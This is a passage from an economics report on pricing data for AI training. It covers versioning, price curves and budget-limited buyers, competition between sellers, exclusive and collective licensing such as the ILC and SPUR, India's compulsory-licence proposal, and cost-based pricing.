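*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a test for whether a monopolist should add a lower-quality version. Adding it pays if that version, sold alone at its most profitable price, would reach a larger share of the market than the better version does alone. The first extract passes because its most profitable price, 30, attracts three buyers, while the whole dataset sells to two. The second fails because its most profitable price, 35, attracts only those same two buyers. A data seller should therefore cut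 what only its best customers need, which might be the newest records, the finest labels or, if it sells a trained model, some of the accuracy.

### Price curves by number of records

A dataset is easy to divide, so the seller can also set a price for every number of records. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Learning to Price Homogeneous Data*, study a seller of interchangeable records, such as images drawn at random from one source. A buyer of type $i$ places a value $v_i(n)$ on $n$ records, for example the accuracy it expects after training on them. Given a price curve $p(n)$, the buyer chooses the number of records that maximizes $v_i(n) - p(n)$.

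Chen and colleagues prove that with $m$ types of buyer, some price curve with at most $m$ steps earns at least as much as any other. Even a seller with a million records therefore needs to offer at most $m$ package sizes. Each type buys only one quantity, so at most $m$ quantities ever sell. The seller can raise the price of every other quantity to that of the next larger one that sells, and nobody will then want the smaller amount.

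Finding the best list is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Diminishing returns make good approximations easier, because once an extra thousand records hardly matter to any buyer, the seller can compare sizes that are far apart. As with versioning, a small package can serve someone who would otherwise go without, and the poorer a substitute the small package is, the more large buyers pay.

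A seller may know how each type of buyer values data without knowing how common each type is. Chen and colleagues propose a method for learning this from sales, assuming that a buyer reveals its type only when it buys. A seller that sets a high price therefore loses sales and also learns little about the buyers it turned away. The method gives all the data to the first customer for free. After that, it estimates the share of each type, adds a margin that shrinks with the number of times that type could have bought, and picks the price curve that would earn the most under these optimistic estimates. Over $T$ customers, the total revenue shortfall relative to the best curve grows roughly as $m\sqrt{T}$, so the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall is about ten times lower with 10,000 customers than with 100. The method suits a marketplace with many small customers better than a news archive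 that only a handful of developers can afford, because the archive would have too few customers to learn from.

#### Buyers with limited budgets

A start-up may expect a dataset to be worth 60 to it but have only 30 to spend. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller*, show that a monopolist facing such buyers can do no better than a price curve that is piecewise linear and convex. The curve has a few straight segments, each at least as steep as the one before, so later records cost more than earlier ones, the opposite of a bulk discount.

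Suppose three buyers value the whole dataset at 30, 60 and 90, and any fraction of it in proportion, but can spend only 10, 30 and 60. The seller's best constant rate is 60 for the whole dataset. The first buyer then buys nothing, the second spends 30 on half of the records, and the third spends 60 on all of them, so revenue is 90. If the seller instead charges at a rate of 30 for the first third of the records, 60 for the second third and 90 for the last, then one third costs 10, two thirds cost 30 and the whole dataset costs 60. Each buyer spends its entire budget, and revenue rises to 100. The first buyer now gets a third of the data, the second gets two thirds, and the third is no worse off. The seller can charge a low rate for the first third to reach the buyer with the smallest budget, then recover that discount from the richest buyer through the higher rate on the last third.

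The proof starts from any price curve and improves it in two steps. Where the curve bulges above a straight line between two of its points, a buyer whose value is proportional to quantity prefers one of those points to anything between them, so replacing the bulge with the line loses no revenue. The seller can then raise the slope of each straight stretch to the next higher value per record among the buyers. No buyer stops buying as a result, because no buyer's value lies between the old slope and the new one. Choosing the lengths of the stretches is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. With $n$ buyers, the best curves need at most $n$ bends across all the seller's datasets together, so a seller with many more datasets than buyers can price most of them at a constant rate.

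When each additional unit costs more, a buyer of an ordinary good could avoid the higher prices by opening several accounts and buying only the cheap first units through each. This doesn't work for data if the seller gives every account the same first records, because the buyer would only get duplicates.

Letting a dataset's rate vary with the amount bought also makes the seller's calculation easier. In *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets*, Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that if each dataset must have one constant rate, getting arbitrarily close to the maximum revenue is computationally hard. They give a fast method for setting constant rates that guarantees at least 63 percent of that maximum.

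The extra revenue from curves may be small. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues constructed a case in which curves earn almost twice as much as constant rates, but in simulations where each buyer wanted to predict house prices in its own region of California, curves earned at most 10 percent more. Their result assumes that the seller knows every budget and that the value of data is proportional to its quantity. In model training, returns diminish, and nobody yet knows how to find the best curve in that case.

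### Menus of partial information

Versions of a dataset can differ in their uses as well as their quality. *The Design and Price of Information* (2018), by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin, shows how a monopolist exploits this. In its model, a buyer has to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and already has an opinion about the borrower that the seller can't see. The seller offers a menu of tests, each with its own price and its own rates of false alarms and misses.

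With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the seller's best menu contains a perfect test and at most one partial test, however many kinds of buyer there are. Bergemann and Bonatti (2018), in *Markets for Information*, stress that the partial test leaves each buyer with only one kind of error, and that the seller never makes it by adding unbiased noise. Their example is a service from the credit bureau Equifax that monitors borrowers for undisclosed debts. It comes in three versions that differ only in how many warning signs they report. If a lender approves every borrower who triggers no warning, the cheaper versions never cause it to refuse a good borrower, but they let some bad ones through.

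Here is a menu of this form with made-up numbers. A correct decision is worth 1 to every lender. A perfect report costs 0.30, and a partial report that identifies half of the bad borrowers and never flags a good one costs 0.10. Without a report, a lender that sees a 30 percent chance of a bad borrower would grant the loan. The perfect report would prevent an error 30 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.30, the same as its price. The partial report would prevent half of those errors, so it is worth 0.15, and the lender buys it for a net gain of 0.05. A lender that sees a 40 percent chance is indifferent between the two reports, and one that sees a 50 percent chance prefers the perfect report.

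Lenders that see less than a 20 percent or more than a 70 percent chance of a bad borrower buy nothing, because they are already fairly sure. The partial report is useless to pessimists. If a lender starts at a 70 percent chance, a report without a warning only lowers it to 54 percent, and the lender still refuses the loan. The seller can therefore offer the cheap partial report to optimists without tempting pessimists, which it couldn't do with a version that was worse for everyone.

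### When buyers can retune their models

A credit report concerns one borrower, whereas a training dataset affects every decision a model later makes. The working paper *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024, revised November 2026) shows that this difference can eliminate the seller's menu of options.

The buyer has a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups, which it trained on its own data. In the main example, the classifier is a safety filter that should flag harmful chatbot responses and let safe ones pass. Half of the responses are harmful. The buyer knows how often its filter errs, but the seller does not. The share of all responses that are safe but flagged (false positives) is $\alpha$, and the share that are harmful but pass (false negatives) is $\beta$. Provider A's filter flags 20 percent of safe responses and passes 40 percent of harmful ones, so its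 $\alpha$ is 0.10, its $\beta$ is 0.20 and its accuracy is 70 percent. Provider B's filter is equally accurate, with an $\alpha$ of 0.08 and a $\beta$ of 0.22. Provider C has a worse filter.

The seller offers supplementary datasets. One that corrects a fraction $q_\alpha$ of the false positives and $q_\beta$ of the false negatives, at a price $t$, gives the buyer a net gain of

$$\alpha q_\alpha + \beta q_\beta - t.$$

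The seller is in effect selling two goods, reductions in two kinds of error, and buyers with the same accuracy can value them differently. Provider A makes up 2.5 percent of the market, B 37.5 percent and C 60 percent. If buyers have to combine the new data with their own in the way the seller recommends, the best menu has three datasets:

| Dataset | False positives corrected | False negatives corrected | Price | Buyer |
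|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted at A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| Targeted at B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

Average revenue per buyer is 0.31. Provider A has no wish for B's dataset, which would improve its accuracy by 0.255 and cost 0.26.

But A doesn't have to follow the recommendation. It can buy B's dataset instead and retune its filter to let everything pass. The filter's own accuracy then falls to 50 percent, but all of its errors are false negatives, which B's dataset corrects. Provider A gets perfect accuracy for 0.26, a net of 0.74, compared with 0.70 if it buys the dataset meant for it. This works because data that identify every harmful response also show that the remaining responses are safe. Every buyer can do this, including C, so if the seller kept the same menu, it would sell only B's dataset and earn 0.26 per buyer.

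The seller's best response is to drop the targeted versions and sell the full dataset to everyone at 0.30, the most A and B would pay to eliminate their errors. This brings in revenue of 0.30. Only C would buy at a higher price, and C would pay at most 0.50 because no filter need be worse than a coin toss. Revenue would then be 60 percent of 0.50, which is again 0.30. Retuning therefore costs the seller about 3 percent of its revenue. C pays 0.05 less than before, while A and B get perfect filters but pay exactly what the filters are worth to them.

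#### The posted-price theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that a single posted price for the full dataset is the best the seller can do whenever the mix of buyers meets a regularity condition. Let $x = (\alpha, \beta)$ be a buyer's pair of error rates and $f(x)$ the density of buyers with that pair. The condition is

$$3f(x) + x \cdot \nabla f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The second term measures how the density changes as both error rates grow in proportion. Buyers may become rarer as their filters get worse, but doubling both error rates can't reduce the density to less than an eighth of its original value. This condition ensures that a single price is best for a dataset only because filters can be retuned. For two ordinary goods that meet the same condition, John Thanassoulis gave a counterexample in 2004 in which the seller earns more by offering lotteries over the goods as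 well as a single price for the pair.

The proof looks first at buyers whose filters are useless, so that $\alpha + \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Some of them flag everything and others flag nothing, but each can switch to the other's behaviour at no cost. They must therefore all get the same surplus from the menu, say $r$. Any buyer with a better filter can also ignore it and act like them, so no buyer may end up with less than their total of $\tfrac{1}{2} + r$. Let $s = \alpha + \beta$ be a buyer's total error rate and $u(x)$ its surplus from the menu. Its total is $1 - s + u(x)$, and since no one has to buy,

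$$u(x) \ge \max(0,\; s - p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - r.$$

The right-hand side is exactly what buyers keep if the seller offers only the full dataset at price $p$. That offer gives every buyer the smallest surplus that retuning allows. The regularity condition completes the argument because Huang and colleagues can write revenue as

$$B r - \int u(x)\,\bigl[3f(x) + x \cdot \nabla f(x)\bigr]\,dx,$$

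where $B$ depends only on how many buyers have useless filters. As long as the bracket is never negative, giving less surplus to the other buyers can't reduce revenue. All that remains is to choose the $p$ that makes $p$ times the share of buyers with $s \ge p$ as large as possible.

If every possible pair of error rates is equally common, that share is $1 - 4p^2$, and the best price is about 0.29. Two thirds of buyers pay it. The third that go without already have filters that are more than 71 percent accurate, though they would still have gained from the data. Of all the value the dataset could create, the seller collects 58 percent, buyers keep 23 percent and 19 percent is lost. When everyone can retune, the seller can't profitably offer a menu of degraded versions, which might have served some of the excluded buyers.

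Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to classifiers with more than two classes, provided the buyers' own datasets share a clean part and differ only in how errors got into the labels.

### What the single price depends on

In this model, the seller can supply any dataset at no cost, including one that removes every error. A fixed cost for making the data would not change the price, for the same reason as in the five-buyer example. A cost that rises with quality would change it, because the seller could save money by selling lower-quality data to buyers who have little to gain. The proof also relies on perfect data bringing all buyers to the same accuracy, whatever data they had before. It is hard to think of a training dataset that makes a model perfect. With imperfect data, buyers' own records would still affect their accuracy, and selling a second version might be profitable.

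Huang and colleagues also assume that, once the true answer is fixed, errors in the buyer's data are independent of errors in the seller's. But two datasets drawn from similar web pages, or labeled by annotators who find the same cases difficult, will often be wrong on the same cases. Independence also prevents the seller from targeting one buyer's particular mistakes, because a partial dataset corrects a random share of each type of error. Ai and colleagues allow the seller to tailor data to each buyer's question, and in their model the seller captures the buyers' entire gain from the data. There is therefore less reason to expect a single price when a seller can target each buyer's weaknesses more precisely.

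A third assumption is that the seller knows how error rates are distributed among buyers. In the example where all error rates are equally common, a seller that wrongly charges 0.20 loses 13 percent of its revenue, and one that charges 0.40 loses 25 percent. A seller could learn the distribution from its sales, as Chen and colleagues describe, but only if it makes enough of them.

The least realistic assumption may be that a correct decision is worth the same to every buyer. It implies that a bank and a hobbyist with equally good classifiers would pay the same for the same data. In practice, buyers probably differ more in how much they have at stake than in their error rates, and the theorem does not cover a seller whose buyers differ in both.

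Finally, the buyer has no other source of data. If a free public dataset instead removed half of every buyer's errors, the seller's data would be worth half as much to each buyer, and the best single price would fall from 0.29 to about 0.14.

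## What happens when a few sellers each hold part of what buyers need?

A second seller can lower or raise the price, depending on whether buyers can use its data instead of the first seller's or need both.

### Identical datasets

Suppose two companies have each photographed every street in the same city. Twenty developers would each pay up to 100 for one set of pictures and have no use for a second. If both companies charge 80 and split the customers, each takes in 800. A company that cuts its price to 79 gets all twenty customers and takes in 1,580. Its rival then does better by charging 78, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of delivering a copy, which is close to zero.

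Two bakeries would probably stop cutting prices well before this point, because the cheaper one sells out and the other can charge the remaining customers more. A data seller never sells out, so a slightly lower price can always win the whole market. The money already spent on taking the pictures doesn't keep prices up either, because neither company can recover it by refusing to sell. A second firm that foresees this won't photograph the same streets, so the first may keep its monopoly even though anyone could legally repeat its work.

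Real datasets usually overlap only in part. Suppose two sellers each own a set of pictures, and a developer values either set alone at 100 and both together at 130. Each seller can then charge 30, the amount its pictures add to the other set. If one seller charged 31, the developer would buy only the other's set. The developer pays 60 for both and keeps 70 of their value, whereas a single owner of both sets who knew their value to the developer could charge 130. The more the datasets differ, the more each seller can charge.

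### Datasets that are useful only together

In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the opposite case, using copper and zinc, which a brass maker needs together. A data example could be a hospital's scans and a laboratory's genetic records from the same patients, if neither is any use to a developer without the other. In this example, developers' values for the pair are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the sellers can't tell developers apart.

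If one company owns both datasets and charges $P$ for the pair, a share $1-P$ of developers buy. Revenue is $P(1-P)$, which is highest at a price of 1/2. At that price, half the developers buy and the company earns 1/4.

With separate owners charging $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first owner earns $p_1(1-p_1-p_2)$ and does best at

$$p_1 = \frac{1-p_2}{2}.$$

The second owner faces the same problem, and each price is the best response to the other when both owners charge 1/3. The pair then costs 2/3, only a third of developers buy, and the owners earn 1/9 each, or 2/9 together. Developers face a higher price than under a monopoly, and the sellers together earn less.

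The two owners could have charged 1/4 each and shared the monopoly revenue. But if the hospital expects the laboratory to charge 1/4, it can raise its own income from 0.125 to 0.141 by asking 3/8. The higher price drives away some developers, and the laboratory bears part of that loss because its sales fall too. The laboratory has the same temptation. Adding more owners makes the result worse:

| Separate owners | Price of the full set | Share of developers who buy | Sellers' joint revenue | Buyer surplus |
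|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.005 |

This table fits better where a developer needs every piece. In music, for example, one company often owns a song and another owns the recording, and a developer that wants to license the recording for training may need licenses from both. The table does not fit every publisher on the web. A chatbot developer can leave out almost any one newspaper, so newspapers are much closer to the street photographers than to the hospital and the laboratory.

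The calculation also assumes that sellers post prices without knowing what buyers would pay. If there is one developer and everyone knows it values the pair at 0.8, the owners have no reason to ask for more than 0.8 in total, though they may still fail to agree on how to divide that amount.

### Why prices may never settle

Most markets mix these cases, and buyers differ in what they need. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues study such markets in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*. Each seller sets a price per record. Each buyer has a fixed budget and buys records in order of how much precision they add to its estimate per dollar, starting with the highest, until it runs out of money or useful data. Prices are in equilibrium if no seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

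A data seller can gain by undercutting other sellers, and Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show that an equilibrium need not exist. For rival goods in the same setting, the prices that match demand to supply are an equilibrium, because a seller that already sells its whole stock can't gain by undercutting anyone.

Their example has two sellers, one rich buyer and many poor ones. Suppose there are ten poor buyers with 1 each to spend and a rich buyer with 10. The rich buyer wants only the better dataset. Poor buyers can use both, but the better one improves their estimates ten times as much. They therefore buy the better dataset first if it costs less than ten times as much as the basic one, and otherwise start with the basic one. Any buyer can buy a fraction of a dataset. The prices might then move like this:

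| Price of better dataset | Price of basic dataset | Revenue from better | Revenue from basic | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 9.9 | Better dataset falls to 9.8 |
| 9.8 | 0.99 | 19.8 | 0 | Basic dataset falls to 0.97 |
| 9.8 | 0.97 | 10.1 | 9.7 | Both sellers keep undercutting |
| 5.0 | 0.49 | 10.1 | 4.9 | Better dataset returns to 10 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 15.1 | 4.9 | Basic dataset returns to 0.99 |

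The last move leads back to the first row. Undercutting stops in the fourth row because the seller of the better dataset earns more by charging 10 than by cutting its price again. A cut to 4.8 would bring in 4.8 from the rich buyer and 10 from the poor ones, 14.8 in all. A price of 10 brings in the rich buyer's whole budget and the 0.51 that each poor buyer has left after buying the basic dataset, 15.1 in all. The seller of the basic dataset then has no competition for the poor buyers' first dollar and can double its price.

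Very low prices aren't stable either. If the better dataset cost 1 and the basic one 0.1, the seller of the better one would earn at most 11, but could earn 19 by charging 10.

A seller might not bother to change its price for a gain of one percent, so Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also studied how large the gain can be. They constructed a market in which, whatever the two prices are, at least one seller can raise its revenue by more than 36.3 percent by changing its own price. This means the market has no 1.363-approximate equilibrium.

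That market is extreme. The number of poor buyers grows without limit, and the rich buyer has 86 percent as much money as all of them together. With a thousand poor buyers, each would value the better dataset 733 times as much as the basic one.

Unusually, the buyers also get no benefit from money they don't spend, so a poor buyer will pay 0.99 for the basic dataset no matter how little it improves the estimate. This may describe a research group whose grant can be spent only on data. A company would compare the price with what it could earn from the data, so a seller could not get the company's whole budget for a nearly useless dataset.

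#### What price curves can and can't fix

Convex price curves, which charge more for later records, are the best that a single seller can do with such buyers, but they don't restore an equilibrium when there are two sellers. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove this with two equally valuable datasets, one rich buyer and some poor buyers with 1 each. In the two-buyer case, the rich buyer has 3, so the sellers can earn at most 4 in total. Whatever curve one seller chooses, the other can choose one that earns it more than 2. The sellers can't both earn more than 2, so at least one of them can always earn more by changing its curve. For example, if both charge a constant rate of 2 for the whole dataset and buyers split their spending evenly, each seller earns 2. If one then cuts its rate to 1.99, it earns 2.99, with 1 from the poor buyer and 1.99 from the rich buyer, who buys its entire dataset.

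Ray Chaudhury and colleagues do prove a weaker kind of stability. There is always a set of convex curves from which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a constant rate. The proof first lets each seller draw its constant rate at random, for example 4 or 8 with equal probability. A fixed-point theorem shows that some combination of these lotteries leaves no seller with a better constant rate. Each seller then replaces its lottery with a curve, which in this example sells half the records at a rate of 4 and the other half at 8. The curve can bring in less than the lottery, because a buyer who has paid for the cheap half has less left for the expensive half, but it always brings in at least half as much.

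The guarantee is weak because a seller that could double its revenue would have a strong reason to do so. It also doesn't cover sellers who switch to another curve. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues reply that finding the best curve is computationally hard, so in practice sellers may try only simple prices.

Their simulations gave much better results than the theory. They randomly divided news headlines, each paired with later stock movements, among 5 to 25 sellers. The 5 to 20 buyers had equal budgets and wanted to predict stock movements on different days. They estimated how useful a seller's headlines were to a buyer by training a simple classifier on the headlines and measuring its errors on that buyer's days. Sellers started with the same mix of prices and moved a tenth of the way toward a better one in each round. Prices settled within 137 rounds in every run, and no seller could then gain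 by switching to a constant rate. The final price curves had at most two steps on average.

These runs are some evidence that price cycles are rare, but they left out most of the conditions that cause the cycle in the example. Every buyer had the same budget, there were at least five sellers, and dividing the headlines at random made the datasets similar in quality. A market with two unequal archives, one very rich developer and many start-ups would be a harder test.

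Contracts probably also keep actual prices steady. A seller can't easily undercut a rival's secret price, or take a customer that has signed a five-year deal, as OpenAI did with News Corp. Where no stable prices exist, similar buyers will probably pay very different amounts depending on when they signed.

### Keeping data from a rival

Exclusive licences change the competition between sellers because they limit the number of copies for sale. Suppose two rival developers want the street photographs. Each gains 100 if it alone has them and 40 if both do. With ordinary licences, the two photographers undercut each other, so both developers get the photographs for almost nothing.

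If each photographer commits to selling to only one developer, there are only two licences, and a photographer who has sold one has nothing to gain from lowering the price. Once the first developer holds one licence, the second would pay up to 40 for the other. But the first would pay up to 60 to keep it from the second, because it gains 100 if the second has no licence and 40 if it does. It would pay this even though the extra pictures add nothing to its own model. Exclusivity therefore lets both sellers charge for data that would otherwise sell for almost nothing.

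Economists call the effect of one firm's purchase on another firm an externality. *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh, Horel and Rui, 2024) finds that a seller's maximum revenue rises when firms can pay to stop the seller from supplying others. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen) studies buyers who choose freely among sellers with posted prices. Each buyer ignores the harm its purchases do to competitors, so the result can be poor for buyers as a group. A charge on transactions can improve it. But the paper measures welfare by the benefit to the firms that buy data, and consumers may well be better off when two firms have good models than when one does.

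It isn't clear how often developers pay for exclusivity. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, write that technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements. But News Corp's reportedly exclusive deal with OpenAI did not keep its journalism from Meta. An exclusive licence for one newspaper is worth little if a competitor can train on another, so most exclusive deals are probably with owners of specialist data.

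### Selling jointly

If the hospital and the laboratory sell their data together, buyers and sellers both gain, because the price of the pair falls from 2/3 to 1/2, more developers buy, and the sellers' revenue rises. If the two photographers sell jointly, they stop undercutting each other. With developers' values again running from 0 to 1, the price rises from about zero to 1/2, half the developers don't buy, and buyer surplus falls from 1/2 to 1/8. A joint licence can therefore solve the problem that Cournot described, or it can create a monopoly.

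An outsider may not know which kind of data a pool contains. One safeguard is to let members keep selling separately, which *Efficient Patent Pools* (Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, 2004) analysed for patents. The photographers' pool would then break up, because each member gets 1/8 from it but could get almost 1/4 by selling its own pictures at 0.49. The hospital and the laboratory's pool would last, because their separate prices would add up to more than the pool's price.

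Joint selling also saves the cost of negotiating. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, put the number of content licensing deals with AI companies at about 280 in April 2026. An organiser of the RSL Collective, a licensing body for web publishers, told the publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2026) that AI companies would need 100,000 deals without joint licensing. If each contract took 3,000 dollars of lawyers' time, that would cost 300 million dollars before any publisher got paid. A small website whose articles are worth 500 dollars to a developer would probably have no licence without a joint one, so the pool would not be raising a price that competition had set.

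#### Yahoo's licence

The RSL Collective, now the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), announced its first customer in November 2026. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo will pay a single fee for access to all the collective's content. The amount is secret, but the fee is a percentage of revenue, and that percentage rises as revenue grows. This should make the licence cheap for a newcomer. The collective has more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms as members, according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

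The licence covers answers in Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, so it isn't a price for training data. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher, according to the rule quoted in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Dividing the collective's money this way would be harder for training, because a search engine can log which articles it looked up, but a training run uses all of them at once and no log shows which ones made the model better.

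Articles are often close substitutes in search, like the enchilada recipes, so a pool is more likely to raise prices there than in a market for matching medical records. The ILC's backers openly seek more bargaining power. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* quotes the aim to "strengthen negotiation leverage for all publishers". Buyers' main protection is that membership is not exclusive, so publishers can still make their own deals. This helps a developer that wants content from a large newspaper, which has staff to negotiate, more than one that wants content from thousands of small sites.

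The organisers compare the collective with ASCAP, which licenses songwriters' music to broadcasters and others. Because ASCAP brings together so many competing songs, American court orders going back to 1941 restrict what it can do. Its members can license separately, and a federal judge sets the fee if negotiations fail. The ILC would probably attract similar scrutiny if it came to control most of what developers need.

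So far the collective has nothing like that power. Yahoo was among the publishers that backed its licensing standard at launch, according to Engadget, so Yahoo's signature doesn't show that the collective can get a reluctant developer to sign. Guaglione also reports an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. For a company with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars, that would be at least 1.5 billion a year, about thirty times what News Corp averages from OpenAI. No developer is known to have agreed to anything close to that.

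An older British scheme suggests that a joint licence can earn more modest sums. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) collects fees from businesses and universities that use short extracts from books and magazines. It distributes about 50 million pounds a year, or a little over 10,000 pounds per member, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*.

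#### The SPUR coalition

Larger news publishers have taken a looser approach. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that SPUR gained more than 40 members in October, including the *New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and *The Economist*.

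SPUR's stated aim is to agree on common standards for AI licensing deals, which is different from selling a joint licence. Common rules for reporting how a chatbot uses articles would make deals cheaper to negotiate and let each publisher set its own price. A common minimum price would work more like a pool of substitutes. The members also want fair payment terms, and how far the coalition goes in defining them matters a good deal to buyers. If the publishers bargained as one group with an alliance of buyers, there would again be one seller and one buyer.

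### Licences with royalties set by government

A government can also remove sellers' power to set the price. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that under a compulsory or statutory licence, a user needs no permission if it follows the rules and pays the official rate. The Alliance, a trade body for publishers, calls such licences "generally disfavored". It distinguishes them from extended collective licences, under which an organisation can license a whole sector's work, including that of non-members, unless an owner opts out.

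India's trade department, DPIIT, published a detailed proposal for a compulsory licence on 8 December 2025, which LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* summarises. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access, and would owe royalties to the owners. Owners could not opt out, the legal publisher Mondaq notes. Royalties would be due only after a developer launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*. A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a percentage of the AI system's gross global revenue, Legal Service India reports, and a new body would collect and distribute the money.

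Such a royalty has advantages for a non-rival good. At a rate of 2 percent, a developer with revenue of 100 million dollars would pay 2 million whether it trained on ten thousand works or ten million, so it would have no reason to leave out any work that helps. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing. No owner could hold up a project by refusing to sell, and separate owners could not add their prices together as Cournot's sellers do.

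The drawback is that the payment depends little on what the data are worth. A company whose product depends mostly on its own records would pay the same percentage as one that relied entirely on other people's books. The committee would also have few market prices to guide it, since private deals are mostly secret and compulsory licences would replace many of them. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the proposal, predicts that owners will sue over the gap between the official rate and what they could have earned in a free market. It also argues that the scheme conflicts with the wishes of authors who let anyone use their work for free.

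The proposal has stalled. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared its second paper, which the government had promised by February. The United States has been moving in a different direction. Jurcys and Fenwick describe White House recommendations from March 2026 that leave fair use to the courts and suggest that Congress look into voluntary licensing. A 2025 Senate bill would instead require developers to get explicit consent before training.

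India's plan, if adopted, would apply only to data that buyers can lawfully access, so it would have little effect on the strongest data monopolists. A hospital could still refuse to share its private scans or charge whatever it liked for access.

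## Can the price follow what the data cost to make?

Cost-based pricing, also known as cost-plus pricing, starts from what a seller spent on a dataset and adds a margin. It is an obvious way to limit a monopolist's price, because a regulator can ask for the seller's accounts but can't look up what each developer would pay. The imaginary medical image company might have spent its 2 million dollars like this:

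| Cost | Dollars | When the company pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the images | 500,000 | Once |
| Rights and patients' consent | 200,000 | Once |
| Cleaning, such as removing names and duplicates | 150,000 | Once |
| Labelling by doctors | 1,100,000 | Once |
| Storage | 50,000 | Over the life of the dataset |
| Delivery | 50 | For every customer |

The dataset costs 2 million dollars to make, however many customers buy it, and 50 dollars to deliver to each customer. A cost-based price therefore needs a rule for dividing the 2 million among customers.

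A seller can't work out a price from the cost of rights when it pays for them with a share of that price. HarperCollins, for example, owes its authors half of each fee, so it doesn't know this cost until it has set the price.

### Dividing the cost among buyers

The five buyers in the earlier example value a dataset at 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10. Suppose it cost 100 to make and costs nothing to copy. Splitting the cost equally gives a price of 20, but the buyer who values the dataset at 10 won't pay that, so the seller takes in only 80. If the seller splits the cost among the other four instead, the price rises to 25 and the buyer who values it at 20 leaves as well.

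| Buyers the seller counts on | Price | Buyers who pay | Revenue | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 150 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 75 | 135 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 3 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The price depends on the number of sales, which depends on the price. In this case, the seller can cover its cost of 100 with three buyers at 33.3, two at 50 or one at 100. A seller that expects two customers charges 50, gets two and concludes that its forecast was right. It can't tell from its accounts that a third customer would have paid 33.3.

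Buyers as a group are much better off at a price of 33.3 than at the monopoly price of 70, where their total surplus is only 30. But to find the lower price, the seller or a regulator has to know what the third buyer would pay, and cost-based pricing was attractive because it seemed not to require that information.

If the dataset cost 150, no single price could recover that amount, because too few buyers would pay an equal share however many ways the cost was split. Three buyers would pay a fifth of the cost, two would pay a third, one would pay half, and none would pay all of it.

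A small increase in the margin can raise the price sharply. With a margin of 20 percent, the seller must collect 120, which three buyers paying 40 each just cover. With 25 percent, it must collect 125, so the third buyer leaves and the price for the other two rises to 62.5. A margin of 40 percent brings the price to 70, which the monopolist would have charged anyway.

### By-products, shared costs and inflated bills

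A seller without rivals has no reason to charge 33.3 instead of 70, so a contract or a law would have to impose the lower price. The seller can then dispute what counts as a cost.

Many datasets are by-products of another business, such as the posts on Reddit, which earns money from advertising. Supplying the posts costs Reddit almost nothing extra, while running the whole forum costs a lot, though advertisers already pay for much of it. An accountant could defend a price near either figure. A low price does less harm here than in the image company's case, because people would keep posting even if Reddit earned nothing from developers. A low price could still lead Reddit to stop selling the data, unless the law required it to supply them.

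Other costs are shared by several datasets. Suppose a hospital group spends $1 million on a system that removes patients' names from 900,000 chest X-rays and 100,000 scans of a rare disease. Dividing the cost by the number of images assigns $100,000 to the rare scans, while dividing it equally between the two collections assigns them $500,000. Under a cost-based price limit, the group would want to assign as much of the cost as possible to the rare scans, because it has no competition for those, whereas developers can get chest X-rays elsewhere.

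The seller also knows its costs better than anyone who might check them. With a fixed 10 percent margin, half a million dollars of unnecessary labelling adds 50,000 dollars to the profit the seller may collect. A firm with competitors would lose customers by wasting money this way, but a monopolist may not. In the five-buyer example, a seller that spent 100 and reports 140 can charge the monopoly price of 70 without adding any margin.

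### What a replacement would cost

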